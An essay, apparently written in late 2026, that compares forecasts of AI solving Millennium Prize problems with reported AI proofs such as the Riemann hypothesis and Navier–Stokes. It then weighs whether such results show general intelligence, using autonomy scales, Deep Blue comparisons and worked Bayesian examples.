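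The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the medians were 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

The superforecaster in that interview, Dan Mayland, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His biggest reason for optimism was Demis Hassabis's remark at the start of 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was off by only a couple of months, although OpenAI made the announcement, not DeepMind. Mayland's forecast for 2027 was low almost entirely because he assumed that the Clay institute would have to recognise the solution under its prize rules. Those rules require a two-year wait, so someone would have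 had to publish by the end of 2025.

The same reasoning affects the forecasts for 2030. Anyone who took the two-year wait into account was estimating the chance of a published solution by the end of 2028, which would leave the institute time to act. The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would find a proof by 2030 was therefore presumably higher than 20%. Even so, the 20% forecast looks too low now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis four years before the deadline.

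### Metaculus and the markets

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, set a stricter test. Its question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) also requires the AI's proof or disproof of a Millennium problem to be published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. In January 2025, the median forecast was December 2033. By June 2026, it had moved to December 2035, and the estimated chance of success before 2030 had fallen from 39% to about 27%.

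The forecasts had therefore moved in the wrong direction just before the results arrived. But only 17 people had contributed by June, so the forecasts are weak evidence of what informed people believed. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), written in May about another AI proof, one contributor was betting that progress would not level off. The contributor expected AI to solve many more problems, and thought mathematicians would find it hard to claim that these had been easier than they looked.

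Other questions had looser conditions. On Metaculus, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI will solve the next Millennium Prize Problem, whenever that happens, and the forecast stood at 38% in November 2025. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa) set a deadline of July 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. A similar play-money market, copied on Mantic, listed the "Diophantine Equation" among the six open problems and left out P versus NP, so a proof of P ≠ NP might not have counted.

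Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether the question is about a solution or a prize. Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* closed at 58% with 182 forecasters, though its title doesn't require AI to be involved. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* had a market price of 13% in June 2026 for an award before 2028.

Even 13% was hard to justify, because under the normal rules an award before 2028 requires a solution published by the end of 2025, and there was no leading candidate by then. Traders in the same market put the chance of an award before 2029 at 33%, up from 17% in April according to Octagon AI, though that would require publication by the end of 2026. Some traders may have expected a solution within months, but others had probably not read the institute's rules.

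### One proof under four wordings

The table shows where the Riemann proof and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof stood in early December 2026 under four different conditions.

| What the forecast requires | Riemann proof | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 | Yes | Does not apply |
| A report of a solution from the Clay institute, and AI help that experts judge essential | Open | Open |
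| An AI "operating independently", and publication in a refereed journal | Open, but probably no | Open, but disputable |
| An official Millennium Prize for a positive proof | Open | Open, but possibly excluded |

The top row comes from an even-odds bet made in December 2024. Matt Schwartz bet that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and the mathematician Daniel Litt bet against it. Mowshowitz reports that Schwartz won $200. The bet shows only that Schwartz put the chance of a proof at 50% or more and Litt put it at 50% or less, so Litt could have thought a proof almost impossible.

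The Forecasting Research Institute's question, in the next row, requires "credible reports" from the Clay institute that someone has found a solution. Suppose a journal publishes a full account of the Riemann proof in March 2027. The Clay institute could not normally consider a prize until March 2029, so on Mayland's reading the 2027 question would resolve as "no", although the proof dates from 2026. The 2030 question would depend on whether the Clay institute acted within the following 21 months. The institute took seven years to act on the Poincaré conjecture. But the written criterion does not mention a prize. If the Clay institute announced in 2027 that the hypothesis was solved, without awarding a prize, the forecasters' organisers would have to decide whether that was enough.

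The question also requires most of a panel of five specialists to agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alpöge's account of Claude's contribution makes this likely for the Riemann proof. A successful repair of Masullo's separate manuscript would make the last condition harder to meet, but the specialists could still conclude that nobody else would have found Claude's particular argument.

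The Riemann proof probably doesn't qualify under the Metaculus wording, even if a journal accepts it, because of Alpöge's guidance. OpenAI's agents worked with less guidance, but the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models. Whoever resolves the question would have to decide whether agents managed by OpenAI's staff were "operating independently".

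The award market's rules generally exclude a "counterexample or disproof", but the Clay Mathematics Institute will consider a resolution of Navier–Stokes or P versus NP in either direction. If the institute awarded a prize for showing that the fluid equations break down, traders could disagree about whether they had won. Whoever wrote the rule may have had no reason to expect such a result. Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years earlier nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity.

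### How surprising the Riemann proof was

As recently as July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. Just before Alpöge's announcement, their forecast was 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many users don't update their predictions, so a careful forecaster would have named an earlier year, though probably not 2026.

Specialists did no better. About five weeks before the announcement, Terence Tao said that the hypothesis needed "something beyond current AI" and suggested 2050. His broader forecast, in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, was much more accurate. He expected AI to work through the literature within a few years and solve large numbers of conjectures, including a few high-profile ones. October's result restricting where the zeros can lie had already shocked Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford. In the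 Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, he calls the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

Claude also underestimated what it could do. When asked for the chance that such an effort would succeed within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and said any estimate above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. It later explained that it should have taken the question itself as a hint that a proof might already exist.

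A few people got the date almost right. On 20 July a writer called Myk posted a story in which the hypothesis is proved on 21 November 2026, the day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof. But in the same story an AI claims in January 2027 that P = NP, and someone overturns Gödel's theorems that February. With enough people posting imaginary futures, one was likely to name the right week, and readers remember that one. Schwartz's bet is better evidence of foresight because he risked money on a single prediction with a fixed deadline.

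After the proof, a real-money market on whether someone would resolve P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but called the jump an overreaction. He also thought the market's 16% chance of a verified solution by the end of 2026 was too high. Forecasters still had little data to extrapolate from. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), written in October, recommends First Proof, a benchmark of research problems, as probably the most complete measure for mathematicians, but warns that it hasn't run long enough to show a trend.

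### What changed in forecasts of general AI

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved much less. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provides the clearest before-and-after record. On 16 September, a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. After the November results, he raised his estimate for AGI by 2028 to 65%, Inc. Russia reports.

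That raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. If the mathematical results were his only reason for the change, he considered them about 1.9 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. He may also have been responding to other progress that autumn, in which case the results counted for less.

A modest change fits what Legg had said beforehand. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is not such a task. To pass his test, a system would have to succeed at all of these typical tasks and then withstand months of attempts by human teams to find a weakness. He placed exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, under "full" AGI, which he expected three to six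 years later. If a famous proof belongs in that category, AI has reached part of full AGI before he was willing to say it had reached minimal AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in December 2024 that people should imagine an AI proving the hypothesis and react immediately, because they would predictably hear that news one day. Mowshowitz agreed at the time, and wrote after the proof that his views had mostly not changed, since earlier advances in mathematics had already changed them. This reasoning is consistent, but it applies better to whether AI would find a proof than to when. Someone who was certain that AI would prove the hypothesis, but expected it to happen in 2035, still learned that progress was nine years ahead of their forecast.

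The Forecasting Research Institute's experts had expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem well before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. Their answers for 2030 and 2040 imply a 50% chance of a recognised solution by around 2037. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The definition required AI to outdo at least 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An expert who expected a fixed gap of about 13 years between the two would now have to move their AGI forecast to around 2040, while one who thought they had little to do with each other could keep it at 2050.

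People have offered several reasons why mathematics moved faster. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the University of Montreal, says in Standart's *AI реши задача на хилядолетието с награда за 1 милион долара* that mathematics is easy for AI because people can give a computer a clear goal, which they can't do for a beautiful poem. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* predicts that fields will resist AI longer the more they depend on experiments. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, expects the gap to close, arguing in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* that other fields are no longer limited by intelligence but by "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Testing of AI-proposed drugs has been slow, which suggests that these could still take years.

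Before the proofs, forecasters disagreed about what success in mathematics would show about AI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, including in mathematics. But it notes that someone who doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards general AI can expect rapid gains on them and still think general AI is decades away. Such a forecaster could have correctly predicted the date of the Riemann proof without expecting general AI any sooner.

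## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The cases differ in ways that a yes-or-no forecast doesn't capture. The table compares who made the main choices, how people checked each result, what it cost and whether anyone understands it.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who chose the approach | General-purpose system? | Check | Cost | Do people understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
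| AlphaFold | Biologists, decades earlier | DeepMind's engineers | No | Blind comparison with measured structures | Total unknown; final training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips | The design, yes; the physics of folding, no |
| Laboratory hypotheses | Scientists, who set the goal | The systems proposed ideas; in most cases experts picked which to test | Mostly yes | A few experiments, mostly on cells | Unknown | The ideas, yes; the biology, only partly |
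| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI) | OpenAI's researchers, from the Clay list | The agents, with people arranging for ideas to move between groups | Yes | Lean, and a detailed rewrite by two mathematicians | Millions of dollars | Largely |
| October release | OpenAI, though the model may have written some problems | The model, mostly from a single prompt | Yes | Lean for about 42% of the main results | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per published result | Some of it |
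| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge chose the direction; Claude found many of the steps | Yes | Lean and several independent checkers | Unknown | The final steps, but not the central estimate |
| VP ≠ VNP | Leslie Valiant posed it in 1979 | The models, though it is unclear how much people guided them | Yes | Lean; three independent checkers for Anthropic's proof | Unknown | Barely, so far |

AlphaFold is the only specialised system with a row of its own, and also the only one behind a Nobel Prize.

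How well people have checked a result is a poor guide to how well they understand it. Several programs have accepted the Riemann proof, but nobody can explain its hardest part. Biologists can grasp the hypothesis about bacteria and phage tails in a minute, but they needed years of experiments to establish it.

The known costs vary enormously. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the ten results it announced in August took about $2,000 worth of tokens. That is an average of $200 each, while the tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million at public prices, over 30,000 times as much. But the August figure appears to cover only the problems the model solved. The October average is also a poor guide to the best October results. According to The Free Press Journal, the theorem about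 the zeros of the zeta function, which Alex Kontorovich thought worthy of a Fields Medal, was an exception to the fixed procedure OpenAI used for most of the release.

### A scale for autonomy and importance

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, proposed a way to rate AI contributions to mathematics, inspired by the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. The project, at Google DeepMind, gives each result a letter for autonomy:

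- H: people produced the core mathematics, and the AI's part was minor.
- C: people and AI each contributed something essential.
- A: the AI produced the core mathematics without essential human intervention.

A number from 0 to 4 then gives the result's importance, regardless of who found it. A 0 is about as novel as a student exercise, and a 1 is new but too slight for a research paper. A 2 is publishable in a reputable journal, which covers most of what mathematicians write. A 3 is a major advance of the kind the five leading journals publish, and a 4 is a landmark for a generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

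Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, earned an A2 for calculating certain constants in arithmetic geometry. It used techniques from another field, which the mathematicians who raised the problem didn't know. A short "interaction card" records the human contribution, which was three questions. In early 2026, Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result that came close to a 3.

The Riemann proof is best rated C4. Alpöge chose a direction that drew on years of preparation, and Claude found steps that he says he hasn't mastered, so both contributions look essential. The importance is easier to rate, because the scale's examples of a 4 include Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem.

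OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof probably deserves a higher rating for autonomy and perhaps a lower one for importance. If OpenAI's account is accurate, the agents supplied the mathematical ideas, and the scale allows an A even when people pose the question. Someone could still argue for a C, because the successful group received ideas that OpenAI's researchers had arranged to collect from other groups. For importance, the result is at least a 3, but a 4 is harder to defend because many mathematicians cared more about whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

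Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP may have a stronger claim to an A. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the 70-page paper lists an internal Claude model as its author, but a byline is weak evidence of who did which parts of the work.

The scale also leaves out the size of the effort, so one agent answering one prompt gets the same letter as 10,000 agents exchanging millions of messages.

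### Many attempts and a reliable check

Most of these systems made many attempts and used some kind of check to reject the bad ones. The quality of the check matters more than the number of attempts.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a system's answers is right. If it produces 5,000 answers, there is a 99% chance that at least one is right, and a perfect check will find it. Now suppose the check also passes 1% of the wrong answers. On average, about 5 right answers and 50 wrong ones will get through, so anyone who picks one of these at random will be wrong about nine times in ten. Producing ten times as many answers doesn't improve those odds, because ten times as many wrong ones will get through too.

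Aletheia's record on Erdős problems is a real example of an imperfect check. One part of the system drafts a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises it, all in ordinary language, not Lean. In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried it on 700 problems that were listed as open, and 212 answers passed its internal check. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them:

- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
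- 50 were valid, but answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask.
- 13 answered the intended question, though nine of those problems already had solutions in the literature.

Lean would have rejected the flawed proofs, but not necessarily the valid answers to the wrong question.

The check was strongest for the Navier–Stokes, Riemann and VP ≠ VNP proofs, because Lean could test every step. It was only partial for the October release, where more than half of the main results had no Lean proof. But Lean doesn't necessarily guide the search for a proof. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof before another model formalised it, so they must have discarded most of their bad ideas by reasoning and running code.

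AlphaFold's developers could check its predictions against measured structures, but a biologist who uses it on a protein whose structure hasn't been measured can judge the prediction only by AlphaFold's confidence score.

The laboratory systems could produce as many hypotheses as researchers wanted, but most had no quick, reliable way to reject the false ones. Google's tournament, for example, used a language model to judge them. Claude's search for unusual enzymes is a partial exception, because a program can confirm that a stretch of DNA contains evenly spaced repeats, though not what the repeats are for. The agents finished the checkable part of the work within a day.

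### Why mathematics moved before empirical science

Among general-purpose AI systems, the first breakthroughs came in mathematics. But AlphaFold, a specialized system, made its breakthrough in biology in 2020, almost six years before the Navier–Stokes proof. This exception supports the view that breakthroughs come first where results are easy to check, because predictions of protein structure were unusually easy to check.

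Feng and colleagues compare mathematics to a game because nearly everyone agrees on the axioms, the legal moves and the precise statement to prove. A system can therefore check whether it has succeeded without waiting for a lab experiment, such as one that requires growing cells. A clear definition of success also helps developers train a model, because they can reward attempts that work.

Mathematics' advantage doesn't seem to come from having more training data, at least in research mathematics, where Feng and colleagues attribute models' superficial knowledge of advanced subjects to a lack of data. Biology has enormous databases, but most entries don't include the answers biologists want. Mathematicians can also produce reliable data without a laboratory. For example, Google DeepMind trained an earlier system, AlphaProof, on its own proofs after Lean had verified them. AlphaFold's developers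 also trained it on its own confident predictions, but those can be wrong. So data does matter, but part of mathematics' advantage comes from being able to check proofs.

Another explanation is that companies have invested more in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians leaving universities for large technology firms and specialised startups. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University told the magazine that companies see combining machine learning with the precision of mathematics as the key to general intelligence. If he is right, the precision that makes proofs checkable is also one reason companies invested. Drug discovery has attracted a lot of money too. Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in 2025 but still had to postpone its first clinical trials. Investment probably explains some of the gap, especially for Navier–Stokes,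 but more funding can't shorten a year-long clinical trial to a week.

A language model can propose a drug as easily as a proof, but testing the drug takes more time and money than checking the proof. Even in mathematics, checking is the slow step when people have to do it. Aletheia worked through its 700 problems in about a week, and mathematicians then spent almost two weeks narrowing down the answers for specialists to examine closely.

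Reliable checking explains why AI advanced in mathematics before most of biology, but not why it did so in 2026. Lean had existed since 2013. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* still found no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow domains where it searched a predetermined set of possibilities. The models must have become much better at producing attempts worth checking. If that improvement carries over to biology, better hypotheses should reduce the number of experiments needed, even if each one takes as long as before.

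### What none of the cases includes

As of early December 2026, no system in these cases had chosen an important question unprompted and carried it through to an empirical discovery that other scientists accept. Claude's enzyme search probably came closest, but scientists set its goal and did the laboratory work, and the importance of the finding is still unknown. OpenAI's model may have written some of the October problems, but those are in mathematics.

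Published scales of autonomy differ on whether a system has to choose its own question. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using AI in mathematics and machine learning, a person still supplies the research idea even at the highest level. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six levels for science as a whole. At the second highest, the system asks its own subsidiary questions and runs experiments, but within a broad area people have chosen.

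*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open AI model, uses a five-level scale for AI research and development and reserves the top level for systems that also identify their own research objectives. It includes that level as a reference point and doesn't claim that any system has reached it. The project's main contributors rated the AI they used at levels 2 to 4, depending on the task, and saw much more room for autonomy in routine operations than in design. In the main cases here, too, people mostly decided what to work on and the systems did more of the work that followed.

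A system that chose its own questions might not choose good ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore recommends reporting autonomy separately from reliability and from the importance of the discoveries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* warns that an AI pursuing whatever mathematics it finds interesting might produce results that people already know or don't care about.

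## Does a prize-level result show general intelligence?

No system in these cases chose an important question unprompted and answered it by experiment. Most people never do that either, so this doesn't settle whether the systems are generally intelligent. The proofs of autumn 2026 are excellent evidence of mathematical ability but weaker evidence of general intelligence, partly because a system could be very good at mathematics and poor at much else, and partly because people disagree about what general intelligence is.

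### The case for strong evidence

The argument that the proofs are strong evidence of general intelligence has three premises:

1. A system can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, because nobody had the answer.
2. Research combines many abilities, such as planning, reasoning and spotting one's own mistakes.
3. The 2026 proofs came from general-purpose models, not from programs built for one task.

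Conclusion: the proofs are much likelier to have come from a generally intelligent system than from a narrow one.

The point about memorisation is a fairly good answer to two older objections. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin notes that a large enough look-up table could handle any typed question without being intelligent. That is true in principle, but someone would have needed to know a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to fill in the table's entry for it. Other critics call language models "stochastic parrots" that only recombine patterns from their training text. According to a University of California summary by Erika Johnson, they conclude that the models must fail on truly new problems. The models have now solved several, which is why Aaronson used the phrase ironically in the title of his post about the Riemann proof.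 Claude may have found every ingredient of its argument in published papers, but mathematicians also work largely by combining known ideas in new ways.

Research combines many abilities, but the AI system doesn't have to supply all of them. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses how much Alpöge guided the work and how heavily it relied on Lean and Mathlib, which have no equivalent in most fields. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

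Needing a human guide doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Doctoral students are generally intelligent, and hardly any of them could prove the Riemann hypothesis even with a brilliant supervisor. So Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, is too quick when he also argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can't have arrived, because it wouldn't have needed a guide. Alpöge's guidance does make the proof weaker evidence of Claude's abilities. OpenAI's agents had less mathematical guidance on Navier–Stokes, so their proof is better evidence of what they can do, even though it is less famous.

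It is harder to say how much Lean should count against the system. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. They admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. On their approach, the proof is evidence about Claude with Lean, but little evidence of how Claude would do in a field where no software can catch its mistakes.

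The framework also includes abilities that mathematical research barely uses. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. A long proof requires a lot of reasoning and problem solving, but very little perception or understanding of other people.

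The premise about general-purpose models is the strongest of the three. The theorem prover EQP could only search for proofs of a certain kind, and AlphaFold can only predict molecular structures, whereas Claude models have also searched DNA databases and written software. But a model that can attempt almost anything may still be far better at some tasks than at others, especially if its developer trained it heavily on problems that software can grade.

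### Why a person's proof would show more

If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would assume they could also plan a holiday or follow a film. Psychologists have known since Charles Spearman's work in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others. A person's proof is therefore evidence of many abilities that the proof didn't require.

Some AI leaders have reasoned about machines in a similar way. Elon Musk said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* reports a fuller argument from Meta's Alexandr Wang. He thinks AI passed the intellectual demands of everyday engineering and business when it mastered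 the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, in late 2024, and that the Riemann proof shows it has now passed those of nearly every major human field.

A prize-level result wouldn't be enough to show general intelligence, because difficulty isn't a single scale. Machines have always done some things that people find hard while failing at others that people find easy. For example, they could multiply two 20-digit numbers decades before they could recognise a face. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that no single number can measure it without arbitrary choices. It predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others.

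Wang can reply that AI lacks know-how in other fields, not intelligence, but he could explain away any failure this way. A fair test would give a model the manuals, records and tools that a human professional has, and check whether it does the job as well as the professional.

### What Deep Blue showed about expert opinion

People have been wrong before about which tasks require general intelligence. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining more than 100 million positions a second.

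The argument against sufficiency runs as follows:

1. Experts thought world-class chess required general intelligence, mainly because only people had ever managed it.
2. Deep Blue played world-class chess without general intelligence.
3. The belief that famous proofs require general intelligence has much the same basis.

Conclusion: a famous proof isn't enough to show that a system is generally intelligent.

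Both sides have used the comparison with Deep Blue. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster called it a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" (Howlett, 2026, *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*) and asked mathematicians for a serious and unhurried discussion of what to do next. He was using the match to mean a turning point. Marcus used it to make nearly the opposite point about the Riemann proof, describing Deep Blue as an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else".

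The argument from chess depends only on the claim that experts are poor judges of which achievements require general intelligence, and Deep Blue is good evidence for that claim. The best reply is that Deep Blue was a machine for playing chess, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic used general-purpose models. This difference means that the history of chess can't show that the models are narrow, but the argument doesn't depend on their being narrow.

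"Brute force" is also a poor description of how anyone could find a proof like this. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a step in a proof can introduce any definition or intermediate claim. Even with only two choices per line, the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof would be one of about 10²²⁸⁷⁸ possible proofs. No computer could search more than a tiny fraction of them, so Claude and Alpöge must have had very good judgement about which paths were promising. But good judgement can be narrow. AlphaGo considered only a small share of possible moves in Go, and what it had learned about choosing them was useless for anything else.

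### Skill and the ability to learn

The AI researcher François Chollet objects to inferring intelligence from skill, however impressive. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his view, a developer can make a system skilled with enough training data, without giving it any general ability to reason. Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, meaning how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge.

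Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after 100 practice games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is far more intelligent. The Riemann proof shows only the skill Claude has reached, so it can't show how intelligent Claude is by that definition.

In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reply by comparing two chess masters. One takes ten years to reach mastery and the other takes one, yet they play equally well.

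This is right about how well the masters play, but learning speed also matters, because a general system has to cope with tasks it hasn't practised, and learning speed is a good guide to whether it will. A coach who had to pick one of the masters to learn Go by next month would choose the faster learner. A commenter at Daily Nous added that a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs.

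Open problems weaken Chollet's objection somewhat. No developer could have trained Claude on proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, since there weren't any. But a developer could have trained it on huge numbers of related problems, and Anthropic hasn't published how much mathematics Claude practised on. A more direct test would be to invent a small branch of mathematics with its own rules, teach it to a model and a group of students, and count how many worked examples each needed. Chollet designed his ARC puzzles on the same principle. Each has a different rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples.

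### Where the same models do badly

Another argument that a prize-level result would not be enough to show general intelligence is that general intelligence means doing well at many kinds of task, and current systems do badly at some ordinary ones. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to Musk that there was still no car that could drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training. People replied online that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry paying passengers, NDTV reports.

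Another weakness of LeCun's examples is that they concern the abilities of AI as a whole, not those of the systems that found the proofs. Claude wasn't designed to drive a car, and Morris and colleagues' definition of AGI, like many others, excludes physical tasks.

The mathematical work itself provides better examples. Alpöge and Buckmaster's AI models helped to produce a proof about the Euler equations that Lean accepted, but Howlett reports that Buckmaster called the models' English explanation barely readable. Claude's forecast of 0.05% for an effort like Alpöge's suggests that it estimated its own abilities poorly. GPT-6 Astra, which helped to formalise the Navier–Stokes proof, solved only two of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures on a small budget.

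None of these failures is decisive. Plenty of good mathematicians write badly, and Terence Tao's guess of 2050 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was no better than Claude's. Chen and colleagues argue that people are also prone to false memories and biases, and that nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence. LeCun himself doubts that people are general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), he and three co-authors argue that AGI is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

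The most important failures are at tasks that nearly every adult can do. Burnell and colleagues think that a system with a serious weakness in any one of their ten faculties would probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can. They propose testing each faculty with private tasks and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Until someone tests the models behind the 2026 proofs this way, the failures that critics happened to notice are only slightly better evidence about general intelligence than the successes that companies chose to announce, because neither set was collected systematically.

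### Search with a checker, in numbers

A system that isn't generally intelligent might still find a famous proof if it can make a great many attempts and reliably reject the bad ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much this possibility matters. The numbers in the example below are invented.

Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 are generally intelligent. A system picked at random has a 20% chance of being general. Suppose that 60% of the general systems would prove a given famous conjecture, but only 5% of the others would. Then 120 general systems and 40 others would prove it. If the chosen system has a proof, the chance that it is general rises to 120 out of 160, or 75%.

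If search with a checker worked so well that 40% of the systems that aren't general also found a proof, that would add 320 systems with proofs. The chance that a system with a proof is general would then fall to 120 out of 440, or 27%. The proof would be as impressive as before, but it would raise the chance only slightly from the original 20%.

Someone who can't decide between 5% and 40%, and considers them equally likely, should use the average:

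| Chance of a proof if the system isn't general | General systems with a proof | Other systems with a proof | Chance that a system with a proof is general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| 22.5% (undecided) | 120 | 180 | 40% |
| 40% | 120 | 320 | 27% |

A second famous proof from the same system would be weaker evidence of general intelligence than the first, because the first has already made it more likely that systems without general intelligence can produce such proofs. If the chances on each problem are otherwise independent, the second proof would raise the undecided person's probability that the system has general intelligence from 40% to about 53%. A long run of theorems is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A success in a quite different field would be more useful, because skill at searching for proofs couldn't explain it.

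Enthusiasts and sceptics disagree largely about the figure in the left-hand column. Deep Blue and AlphaFold are reasons to put it high, since both did things that had seemed to require much broader abilities. A good reason to put it lower is that specialised theorem provers have been able to search and check for decades, yet none has proved anything as deep as the Riemann hypothesis. If search with a checker were enough, one of them might have done so by now. A sceptic can answer that nobody spent nearly as much money on them.

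Shane Legg's revised AGI forecast suggests that at least one expert is close to the sceptical end. The forecast implied a ratio between the two chances of at most about 1.9, compared with 12 in the table's top row and 1.5 in its bottom row.

### Most people never make such a discovery

If ordinary people are generally intelligent, then general intelligence can't require a prize-level result, because almost none of them ever produce one.

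Chen and colleagues use this reasoning to defend the claim that language models were already generally intelligent in February 2026, months before the famous proofs. They sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains. The lowest, the Turing-test level, includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The middle tier, expert level, includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest, which they call superhuman, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They think the best models had already reached the lower two tiers, and that requiring the third confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

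Chen and colleagues thought the question of general intelligence was already settled, so in their view the Riemann proof mattered for other reasons. One commenter at Daily Nous objected that general intelligence might require forming new goals in response to new situations, and that their commentary had dismissed this too briefly. Chen and colleagues had replied that an oracle that answers every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation.

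An achievement can be rare among generally intelligent systems and still be strong evidence of general intelligence. Suppose the chances of a proof in the illustration were 0.6% for general systems and 0.05% for others. A proof would still be 12 times as likely from a general system, so it would raise the probability of general intelligence from 20% to 75%. A failure would lower it only to 19.9%, because nearly every system of either kind would fail.

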